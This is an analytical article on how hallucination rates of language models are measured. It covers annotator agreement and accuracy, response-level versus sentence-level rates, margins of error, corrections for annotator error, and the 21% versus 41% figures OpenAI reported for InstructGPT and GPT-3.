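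Tang and colleagues required annotators to write a short explanation for every sentence they called inconsistent. The explanations showed that many of the disputed sentences had been flagged because the summary left something out or the sentence strayed from the topic, not because anything was invented. When two annotators flagged the same sentence, their explanations described the same error over 95% of the time.

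Tang and colleagues then reviewed the flagged sentences themselves, with the model names hidden, and removed the false alarms. Another reviewer checked each decision. This review surely improved the labels, but it could only lower the measured rate of hallucination, because it was not designed to look for errors that annotators had missed in the sentences they accepted.

Agreement is far higher when annotators have the right answer in front of them. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic. For one of its two datasets, two annotators labeled 14,059 answers from 17 models to 827 questions by comparing each answer with a verified one. Kappa was between 0.9400 and 0.9768 for every model. In one sample question, the model is asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The reference answer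 gives the University of Damascus, so an annotator can see at once that a reply of "in the year 1945" accepts a false premise.

These are open-domain questions, so the annotators were judging factuality. The kappas mostly reflect how easy judging becomes once someone else has found the evidence. A summary has no answer key, because nobody can list in advance every statement a model might make about a council meeting. Even in the competition's other dataset, kappa fell from 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated to 0.80 for the most detailed classification of the error.

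### How often a trained annotator is right

Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, which Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) also measured in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They trained 18 annotators twice, audited their work and gave them feedback. An individual annotator was then right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time.

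If annotators made mistakes independently and had only two labels, two who agreed would be right about 92% of the time (0.77² divided by 0.77² + 0.23²). The measured figure is a little lower, which suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, so a second annotator catches fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent.

The annotators checked answers to questions against reference texts and gave each sentence one of four labels. "Supported" and "Contradicted" have their usual meanings. "Not Mentioned" is for claims that the text neither confirms nor refutes, such as a figure of over 50,000 casualties at Gettysburg when the passage gives no number. "Supplementary" is for remarks that don't bear on the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", and counts as faithful. An answer is unfaithful if any of its sentences is labeled Contradicted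 or Not Mentioned.

For about the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each item. If the two disagreed, two more labeled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. Before the second round, Chen and colleagues removed several weak annotators, and three people then labeled each remaining item. Majority vote determined the sentence labels. On items with three independent votes, Fleiss's kappa was 0.46.

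They identified the weak annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979. Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method estimates them together with each annotator's reliability:

1. Take a provisional set of true labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label when the true label is "supported" and when it is "hallucinated".
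3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, with more weight on the annotators who now look reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. The first annotator labels a sentence "hallucinated" and the other two label it "supported". The first label gives odds of 9 to 1 that the sentence is hallucinated, and the other two together give odds of 2.25 to 1 that it is supported. The combined odds are 4 to 1 that it is hallucinated, or an 80% chance, although a majority vote would have labeled it "supported". The method also tracks different kinds of mistake separately, so a lenient annotator's "hallucinated" can be strong evidence and the same person's "supported" very weak evidence.

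Chen and colleagues used the model only to choose which annotators to drop, not to weight the final votes. A weakness of the model is that it assumes annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If two hurried annotators keep missing subtle errors that a careful colleague finds, the model may rate the careful colleague as the unreliable one.

### Long sources

Chen and colleagues suspect that long texts caused much of the difficulty. Their reference texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators found hallucinations in 40% of answers based on texts of under 1,000 characters but only 28% of those based on texts of over 5,000. They may have missed more hallucinations when the texts were long. But the rate also varied from 14% to 50% between the study's question collections, so the pattern could instead come from a different mix of questions for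 short and long texts.

Annotators can agree even when the source text is long. In *LongNovel* (2026), two language-technology researchers looked for hallucinations in summaries of novels, and had to identify the sentence containing each error and explain what was wrong. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other kinds, including wrong numbers and invented events. However, typical annotators are not specialists who must justify every mark, and the two researchers could both have missed other errors.

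### Crowd workers, experts and inattention

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) gave different groups the same 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. Four crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled each summary, and so did four freelancers from Upwork. A summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork freelancers passed 64%, and Subbiah and colleagues passed 45% when they did the task themselves. Most of the stories were less than a page long, so long sources can't explain these differences.

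A benchmark with Mechanical Turk labels would therefore have shown the models inventing almost nothing. The figures don't show whether the workers were careless or lacked the skill. Either way, cheap labels here predictably miss hallucinations, because accepting a summary takes no effort.

Subbiah and colleagues next hired three Upwork annotators who had passed a trial exercise, and had them label every sentence and justify each objection. The annotators missed various errors despite a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85, which most researchers would take as proof of good labels. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and boasts that "Her heart was mine", and by the end he has killed her and cut out her heart. The annotators accepted a summary that describes someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, though the mistake is obvious once somebody points it out.

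Expertise was of limited help. Before discussion, the three researchers who acted as experts agreed unanimously on only 46% of the summaries. In their final labels, they marked as unfaithful 13 of the 14 summaries that all three annotators had marked unfaithful, but only 11 of the 21 on which the annotators had split. They also marked as unfaithful 19 of the 61 summaries that the annotators had accepted. The two groups found different errors, and Subbiah and colleagues eventually reviewed and merged labels from several procedures.

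Knowing the subject is different from being skilled at annotation. FaithBench's pilot run included many passages about European sports whose terms the annotators didn't know, and its researchers removed those passages. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), the annotators were two medical experts who knew the terms. They each spent 30 hours on 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients, then another 6 hours reconciling their marks. Before that, they had agreed on an average of 1.55 of the 2.86 unsupported spans per summary. For summaries by language models, they had agreed on 0.67 of 1.14. So even people with the right training independently agreed on little more than half of the errors, though here too some of the gap may come from differences in where they marked the start and end of a span.

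Asking for a single label on a whole summary makes inattention worse. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators call a summary faithful when most of it is, even though the definition allows no unsupported sentences. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the existing whole-summary labels with the average and the worst of each summary's sentence judgments. The average matched the labels better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

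They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence. A person then reread the sentences that all five had flagged in a sample of these summaries, and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. One of the four benchmarks, HaluEval, deserves less weight, since Chen and colleagues list it among those whose labels no human verified. Without it the count is 37 of 51. That is still many unfaithful sentences in summaries that people had labeled faithful, but the search targeted suspicious cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

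One way to miss fewer errors is to mark a sentence as unsupported if any annotator objects to it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) applies both this "strict" rule and a majority vote to crowd workers' labels. The strict rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If three annotators are each right about 77% of supported sentences, and err independently, at least one of them will object to 54% of those sentences.

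### Missed errors or persuasive explanations?

A language model can also help annotators find what they missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary in two older collections of human-labelled news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. The models had to quote a hallucinated span, if there was one, and give a reason. Two of the researchers then rejudged cases where the human label and the two models did not all agree. They rejudged all 41 of these cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

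When both models contradicted the human label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C (71.4%) and 55 of 63 in SummEval (87.3%). With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that models can detect subtle inconsistencies that people miss.

Human annotators probably missed some errors. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if three experts all gave it the top score. In 34 of the reviewed cases, both models found a hallucination in a summary that had passed this test, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in all 34. The articles average about 360 words, so an adjudicator could check a quoted span quickly. The results of Subbiah and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues also make missed errors likely.

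But the adjudicators could see the original label, which came without reasons, and the models' written explanations, and nobody repeated the exercise with these hidden. The paper's breakdown shows that their decisions closely followed the explanations. In 101 of the 141 cases, at least one model had quoted a hallucinated span, and the adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in 94 of them. In the other 40, the original human label was "hallucinated" but neither model had found anything, and the adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in only 13.

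Subbiah and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much a model's suggestions can sway annotators. They had GPT-4 list possible inconsistencies in each summary and asked three new Upwork workers to consider the list before judging. These workers rejected 36 of the 61 summaries that the earlier annotators had accepted, while experts working without the list rejected 19. Some of the extra rejections identified real inconsistencies, but others were mistaken. For one story, all three of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong, and the workers still accepted one of them.

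Most of the errors that Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators accepted were probably real, since the adjudicators could check each one against a short article. The 27 cases where they sided with both models against a human "hallucinated" label are more doubtful, because the original annotators may have seen something they had no chance to explain. A fairer test would show some adjudicators the disputed summaries without any explanations, and show the rest the models' real explanations with a few false ones mixed in.

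## How do labels become a hallucination rate?

Suppose annotators check 200 summaries of five sentences each. They find at least one hallucination in 42 of the summaries. They flag 50 of the 1,000 sentences, and those sentences contain 60 separate hallucinations. Researchers can calculate three different rates from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level rate | Outputs with at least one hallucination, divided by all outputs | 42 / 200 = 21% |
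| Sentence-level rate | Sentences with a hallucination, divided by all sentences | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Hallucinations per output | All hallucinations, divided by all outputs | 60 / 200 = 0.3 |

The sentence-level rate of 5% looks far better than the response-level rate of 21%, though both describe the same summaries. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the hallucinations are spread across summaries. The same 50 flagged sentences would give a response-level rate of 5% if they all came from ten summaries, and 25% if each came from a different summary.

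A low hallucination rate per sentence can mislead, because many documents may still contain a hallucination. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected a patient's care. If each note had twenty sentences and the errors fell at random, about one note in four would contain a hallucination.

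A sentence-level rate can also miss errors. Tang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark errors spanning more than one sentence, because the task was already complex. The summary in which the mayor opens a swimming pool and "she" then resigns could pass such a check.

The choice of rate can reverse a ranking of models. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had annotators mark hallucinated spans in 17,790 responses, one from each of six models for each of 2,965 inputs. GPT-4 had fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5 (485 against 533), but slightly more of its responses contained one (406 against 401). On the task of describing restaurants and bars from structured data, GPT-4 again had fewer spans (354 against 384), but its descriptions were much shorter, so it had more hallucinations per hundred words (0.27 against 0.18).

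### How precise is 21%?

Another 200 summaries from the same model would give a somewhat different rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to estimate how much the rate would vary. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a rate of 21% across 200 summaries, that is √(0.21 × 0.79 / 200), or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, either side of the estimate, from roughly 15% to 27%. Halving that margin takes four times as many summaries.

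(This approximation breaks down when hallucinations are very rare. If annotators found none in 200 summaries, it would give a margin of zero, although a true rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in seven.)

The calculation also assumes that the 200 summaries are independent. Suppose they came from only 40 documents, with five summaries of each. Some documents are harder to summarize because they contain many similar names and incomplete dates, so a model that invents something in one summary of a document is more likely to do so in another. A second summary of the same document therefore provides less new information than a summary of a new document would. In the extreme case, where all five summaries of a document always get the same label, the researchers have only 40 independent observations, and the margin of error grows to 12.6 points.

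Most cases fall in between. If there are *m* summaries per document and the correlation between their labels is *r*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five summaries and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3, which makes the margin 9.8 points. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which account for this dependence by estimating it from the data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

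The same dependence is useful when two models summarize the same documents. Suppose the first model hallucinates in 21% of its 200 summaries, one per document, and the second in 29%. If the summaries are treated as separate samples, the difference of 8 points has a margin of about 8.5, so it could be chance. But if both models tend to fail on the same documents, with a correlation of 0.5, comparing them document by document reduces the margin to about 6 points, and the difference looks real. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no more annotation.

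### Longer answers

A longer answer has more places for something to go wrong. If each sentence has a probability *q* of containing a hallucination, and sentences are independent, the probability that a response of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 5%, a five-sentence response has a 22.6% chance of containing a hallucination and a ten-sentence response has a 40.1% chance. A model could therefore nearly double its response-level rate by writing twice as much, without becoming less accurate per sentence. A model that writes two sentences, each with a 10% chance of a hallucination, has a response-level rate of 19%. This is lower than the five-sentence model's 22.6%, even though the two-sentence model hallucinates twice as often per sentence.

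Hallucinations in real sentences are not independent, so the response-level rate can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. If half the documents led to no hallucinations and the other half led to a 10% chance of one per sentence, the overall sentence-level rate would still be 5%. But the hallucinations would be concentrated in fewer responses, and the response-level rates would be 20.5% for five sentences and 32.6% for ten.

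The rate per sentence can also rise as a response goes on. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations in long summaries concentrate near the end. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in news summaries and answers to questions, but in the restaurant descriptions more hallucinations came in the first half. If each sentence had a 5% chance of a hallucination in the first half of a ten-sentence response and an 8% chance in the second half, the rate for the whole response would be 49%, compared with 40% if the chance stayed at 5%.

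Anyone comparing models by their response-level rates should therefore report the average length of their outputs as well, or give the sentence-level rates too.

### Does a whole-summary label follow the worst sentence?

The length formula counts a response as hallucinated if any of its sentences is hallucinated. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether annotators' labels for whole summaries follow the same rule. They compared those labels with five language models' judgments of each sentence.

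The models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, labeled each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. Taking the minimum of these labels applies the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. If one sentence in ten is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.9. If annotators apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the existing human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

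The results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models, show the pattern:

| Data set | Texts | Average sentences | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

AggreFact-CNN and HaluEval contain news summaries, DiverSumm covers sources such as scientific papers and government reports, and AggreFact-Other consists largely of claims and answers checked against documents. AggreFact-Other and HaluEval were the only two datasets on which the mean did better than the minimum for all five models. For Qwen3-4B on DiverSumm, the minimum scored 0.46 and the mean scored 0.41.

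Inaccurate models could produce this pattern even if annotators were perfectly strict. A single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely lowers the mean. Under the minimum rule, a model that wrongly flags 13% of supported sentences would mark half of all faithful five-sentence summaries as unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the highest error rate at which the comparison would still be informative, and estimated each model's error rate by checking 100 summaries by hand. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29% of sentences, each below the limit for its data set.

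That check offers only limited reassurance. The limit for AggreFact-CNN is 17.5%, but the upper ends of the 95% intervals for all five models are between 22% and 26%. The paper's text puts the intervals below the limits, but its table contradicts this. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the checked sentences were fragments that the annotator could not judge, which left 28 to judge. The calculation also assumes that a model is equally likely to be wrong about supported and unsupported sentences.

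A more basic problem is that many of the "human" labels were never judgments of a whole summary. HaluEval has by far the most precise result, but its 10,000 hallucinated summaries were generated automatically, as *HaluEval* (2023) describes. The faithful half are the news site's own summaries, which nobody checked. Many of the other labels come from finer annotations that the data sets' compilers later combined, often under the strict rule. Of the 2,224 texts outside HaluEval, only about 580 have labels that clearly began as a person's rating of a whole summary.

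Zhang and colleagues' follow-up on smaller units avoids this problem. It used 4,903 sentences that Tang and colleagues' annotators had labeled individually and 5,367 from another collection, MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and the five judging models checked each claim. For every model on both collections, averaging a sentence's claim scores worked better than taking the lowest score. In 13.9% of the sentences that Tang and colleagues' annotators had accepted, each of the five models found at least one unsupported claim, though not necessarily the same one. Zhang and colleagues reread ten of these sentences and confirmed four errors. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386, but was otherwise correct.

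Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the correlations depend on models' labels. But the confirmed errors make it likely that annotators overlook a small mistake in text that is otherwise right, whether or not they are averaging. This would lower response-level rates most for long outputs with a single error. Researchers can reduce this effect by having annotators label every sentence and then applying the strict rule themselves.

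### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

If researchers know how often annotators are wrong, they can adjust the rate. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of hallucinated responses that annotators flag.
- **Specificity** is the share of hallucination-free responses that annotators pass.

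The observed rate consists of hallucinations that annotators caught plus false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If annotators have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed hallucination rate of 21% corrects to (0.21 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 21%, and an observed rate of 41% corrects to 48%. In 1,000 responses with a true rate of 21.3%, annotators would miss 43 of the 213 hallucinated responses and wrongly flag 39 of the 787 clean ones, so the mistakes almost cancel. With a true rate of 48%, they would miss 96 and wrongly flag 26. The gap between two models with these rates would therefore be 27 points rather than the observed 20.

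Those values are assumptions, and the real ones are hard to find. Chen and colleagues' figure of 77% for an individual annotator's accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Using 0.77 for both sensitivity and specificity would turn an observed rate of 21% into minus 4%, because annotators with that specificity would flag 23% of responses even if none contained a hallucination.

The correction can produce negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an automatic judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For the film catalog, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because the estimate of specificity was based on three labels.

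The correction also adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which had been estimated from 32 people without HIV.

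For the 200 summaries, the margin of 5.6 points would grow to 7.5 after the correction even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. If researchers had estimated them by having experts recheck 40 hallucinated summaries and 60 clean ones, the margin would be about 10 points. The corrected rate would then be between 11% and 31%, and even that range may be unreliable, since *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly.

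Simulation can combine this uncertainty with the dependence between responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an automatic classifier that compares comments from peer reviewers. Each of its 10,000 repetitions draws a new sample of whole papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula. For hallucinations, researchers would draw whole source documents instead of papers.

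Borrowing these numbers can easily go wrong in two ways. First, they may have been measured on a different unit, a problem that *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges in its own correction. An annotator who passes 98% of clean sentences would pass only about 90% of clean five-sentence summaries if the false alarms were independent. Second, annotators may not be equally accurate on every model. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate estimates for each group unless there is reason to think the errors are the same. If a newer model's mistakes were subtler and annotators caught only 60% of them, an observed 21% would correspond to a true rate of 29%.

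The correction also needs a right answer for every response in the sample that the experts recheck. A response such as "The council is short of money" may not have one. Researchers can at best report the rate with and without such cases.

### Which prompts go into the test

None of these corrections helps if the prompts are unlike the ones a reader cares about. In *RAGTruth*, the response-level rate was 43.1% overall, but it was 68.6% for restaurant descriptions and about 30% for both question answering and news summaries. Without the descriptions, the overall rate would have been 29%. Source length mattered too. News summaries averaged 0.29 hallucinations for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third.

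Which model has the lower hallucination rate can also depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-4 hallucinated in fewer answers to questions than GPT-3.5 did (48 versus 75), but in more news summaries (74 versus 54).

To learn what users experience, a developer would sample from natural traffic, meaning the requests that users send. OpenAI's InstructGPT rates come from prompts that customers submitted to its API. However, natural traffic is expensive to annotate because most requests may be routine, and annotators then spend their time confirming that summaries are correct. A natural sample can also contain too few difficult cases to show how a model fails.

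Researchers who want to study failures choose harder prompts, which raises the measured rate. Suppose 90% of users' requests are easy, with a hallucination rate of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 60%. Users would see hallucinations in 10.5% of responses, but a test with equal numbers of easy and hard requests would give a rate of 32.5%. A developer who knows the shares can easily correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of the traffic.

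*FaithBench* selects cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. Its researchers started with passages, including some written to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Ten models had summarized each passage. The researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed the noisy ones. Even GPT-4o, which did best, had unwanted hallucinations in 39% of its summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo had them in 44%, but the published percentages imply only 61 summaries per model, so the two models differ by only three summaries.

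Detector disagreement is useful for finding summaries worth annotating by hand, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a model hallucinates because it excludes both obvious hallucinations and obviously faithful summaries. The researchers warn that their rates and rankings hold only for these difficult cases. Weighting can't convert the reported rates into rates for ordinary use, because that would also require human labels for the passages on which the detectors agreed.

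## What rates did OpenAI report for GPT-3 and InstructGPT?

In March 2022, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. A table it had published that January gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and 41.4% for GPT-3, but only 7.8% for the SFT model, an intermediate stage in making InstructGPT. These are all response-level rates.

### How OpenAI collected the labels

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One question was headed "Hallucination". Others asked whether the output failed to follow the task, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The contractors then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt.

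OpenAI gave candidates for the annotation job a screening test. It compared their judgments of which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better with those of its researchers. It also had candidates write answers to sensitive prompts and asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize. OpenAI mainly wanted people who could recognize harmful outputs, and no part of the test specifically measured whether candidates could find an unsupported statement in a summary.

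The test prompts came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. These customers had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, not into finished products. Most prompts were short. The average was 115 tokens (words or parts of words) and the maximum was 1,836. Summarization prompts were longer, averaging 424 tokens among the prompts that OpenAI sorted by use, but a labeler could still read the whole source in a minute or two, so missed errors should have been less of a problem than with long documents.

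Labelers also marked 11.8% of the test prompts as closed-domain. Many of these were probably neither summarization tasks nor questions about a passage. In the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted by use, summarization made up 4.2% and closed question answering 2.6%. If the test prompts had the same mix, at least two-fifths of the closed-domain ones were other tasks, such as rewriting a text or extracting names from it.

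Labelers can easily recognize invented content when the task is to list the place names in an article. It is harder when a customer supplies an email and some bullet points and asks for "a detailed reply", as one sample prompt in the paper's appendix does. A detailed reply has to add something to the bullet points, so the labeler must decide how much added content the customer would accept.

Labelers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and OpenAI generally told them to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. The reported rates may therefore leave out some of the more technical sources.

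### What the instructions asked for

For the final evaluation, OpenAI told labelers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthfulness included keeping to the input on tasks like summarization, and also covered facts about the world. For example, an output should not claim that Hillary Clinton has been in prison, and it should correct the premise if the user asks why she went to jail.

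One of the clearest examples of closed-domain invention appears under helpfulness rather than truthfulness. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output shouldn't say "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend" when the user never mentioned being busy. A labeler who thought of hallucination as a failure of truthfulness might have given such an output a lower quality score but still answered "no" to the hallucination question.

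*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* prints excerpts from the labeling instructions, which it describes as very long, and links to the rest. The excerpts do not define the "Hallucination" label separately. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 of them strongly agreed. They could still have applied the instructions differently from one another.

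OpenAI revised its instructions to labelers during the project. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because these were what it "really" cared about. It had not prioritized them in training because that would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

Even in the final evaluation, labelers could give a higher rating to an output that was much more helpful but only slightly less truthful, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending.

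OpenAI trained the InstructGPT model with the 21% hallucination rate on rankings that put helpfulness first. This priority should not affect the hallucination labels much, because whether an output contains an invented detail doesn't depend on how helpful it is. But a model trained on rankings that put truthfulness first might have had a different rate, and OpenAI did not report that comparison.

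### The two sets of figures

The figures of 21% and 41% come from the introduction to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT as making up information "about half as often" as GPT-3. The other set comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of January 27. The web page now loads its results table by script, but a stored copy shows the numbers that OpenAI published:

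| Model | Rate in the announcement | Rate in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 41% |
| SFT model | 7.8% | None given |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 21% |

The GPT-3 figures agree after rounding, but the InstructGPT figures differ by nearly four points, and neither document explains why. The paper's bar chart of the same measurement has no values printed on its bars, so readers can't use it to confirm either figure exactly. The peer-reviewed version of the paper repeats 21% and 41%.

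InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 according to the paper and about two-fifths as often according to the announcement, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

The SFT model's rate matters more. That model was trained only on example answers, and its rate was less than a fifth of GPT-3's and less than half of InstructGPT's, whichever InstructGPT figure one uses. The rate was higher again after RLHF, whether because of what labelers preferred or because the answers had become longer. A reader who saw only "21% vs. 41%" might wrongly conclude that training on human preferences had halved the hallucination rate.

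OpenAI's announcement also gives scores on TruthfulQA, a test of how well models avoid common falsehoods. InstructGPT scored 0.413, GPT-3 0.224 and the SFT model 0.206, where higher is better. The SFT model scored lowest here even though it was the best of the three at keeping to a source, so whether RLHF made the model more truthful depends on the measure used.

### How many outputs did labelers check?

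The paper doesn't report how many closed-domain outputs labelers rated, but its description of the test set allows a rough estimate. The set had 3,196 prompts, and 11.8% of that is about 377. If labelers rated one output from each model for each of those 377 prompts, the 95% margins of error would be about 4 points either side of 21% and 5 points either side of 41%. OpenAI published no margins of error for these two rates.

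The true margins could be larger or smaller. If labelers rated only a quarter of the closed-domain prompts, the margins would be about 8 and 10 points. If labelers rated outputs from several sizes of each model, the margins would be smaller, but outputs for the same prompt are not independent, so the extra outputs would reduce the margins less than independent ones would.

The 20-point gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is too large for any of this to matter. Its margin of error would be about 6 points with 377 outputs per model, and about 13 points with a quarter as many.

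The SFT model's 9.4-point lead over InstructGPT in the announcement is less certain. The margin of error would be about 5 points with 377 outputs per model, but about 9 with a quarter as many, barely less than the lead itself.

Dependence between prompts from the same customer is probably a small problem, because customers in the test set contributed an average of 1.81 prompts each, compared with nearly 28 in one of the paper's validation sets. A few customers could still have contributed many more than the average, since OpenAI's limit was roughly 200 prompts per organization.

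### Would other labelers have given the same labels?

The paper's agreement figures are for labelers' preferences, so they do not show how consistently labelers identified hallucinations. The labelers who had supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied none agreed 77.3%. If chance agreement is 50%, which ignores ties, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

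Agreement on hallucinations could have been higher or lower than that. Labelers can settle many cases by checking the source, but they have only their own taste to decide which of two poems is nicer. On the other hand, they have to read the source to check for inventions, but not to compare two outputs for style. OpenAI gave no agreement figure for the hallucination label. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons, and if it did the same for hallucinations, it would have had few pairs of labels to compare.

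The main evaluations may also be biased in InstructGPT's favor, because OpenAI had trained it to suit the contractors who did them, using data those contractors supplied.

The original labelers' tastes were evidently not very unusual. OpenAI tested this by hiring a separate group of labelers from the same companies, who did not take the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. OpenAI also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose rankings they had been trained on.

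But these results again measure preferences, and the paper reports no separate hallucination rate from the new labelers. A hallucination label depends less on taste than a ranking does, since the labeler is supposed to compare the output with the source. But the same labelers also scored each output's overall quality, and they may have checked well-written answers less carefully than clumsy ones. Such leniency would probably have helped the SFT model as well as InstructGPT, because the SFT model learned by imitating answers that the labelers had written.

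### One rate for three sizes of model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The bar chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* combines all three sizes "due to dataset sizes". This suggests that OpenAI had too few labels to give a precise rate for each size. An appendix plots the hallucination rates by size but doesn't give the exact numbers.

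InstructGPT's 21% is a combined rate for three model sizes, whose individual rates may have differed widely. All three could have hallucinated in 21% of outputs, or the rates could have been, for example, 32%, 20% and 11%. The difference would matter to a customer who wanted to use the largest model.

On TruthfulQA, the larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A hallucination rate that combines model sizes could hide a similar exception.

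The method of combining results across model sizes can also change the reported rate. The results are described as "collapsed across model sizes" in the March 2022 version of the paper and as "averaged over model sizes" in the peer-reviewed version. Pooling all outputs gives the same rate as averaging the rates for each size if labelers rated equal numbers of outputs from each size. But if there were only two sizes, with rates of 50% and 30%, and labelers rated twice as many outputs from the worse one, the average would be 40% and the pooled rate about 43%.

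The announcement's table has a similar note that results "are combined across model sizes", which also appears in a copy in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The note can't apply to the whole table, because the table's toxicity scores of 0.233, 0.199 and 0.196 match the paper's scores for the 175-billion-parameter models alone when OpenAI prompted them to be respectful. The note may apply only to the results on customers' prompts, which include the hallucination rates.

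### Prompts that suited InstructGPT

Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, so most were instructions. GPT-3 often treated an instruction as text to continue. In the announcement's example, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responds with similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

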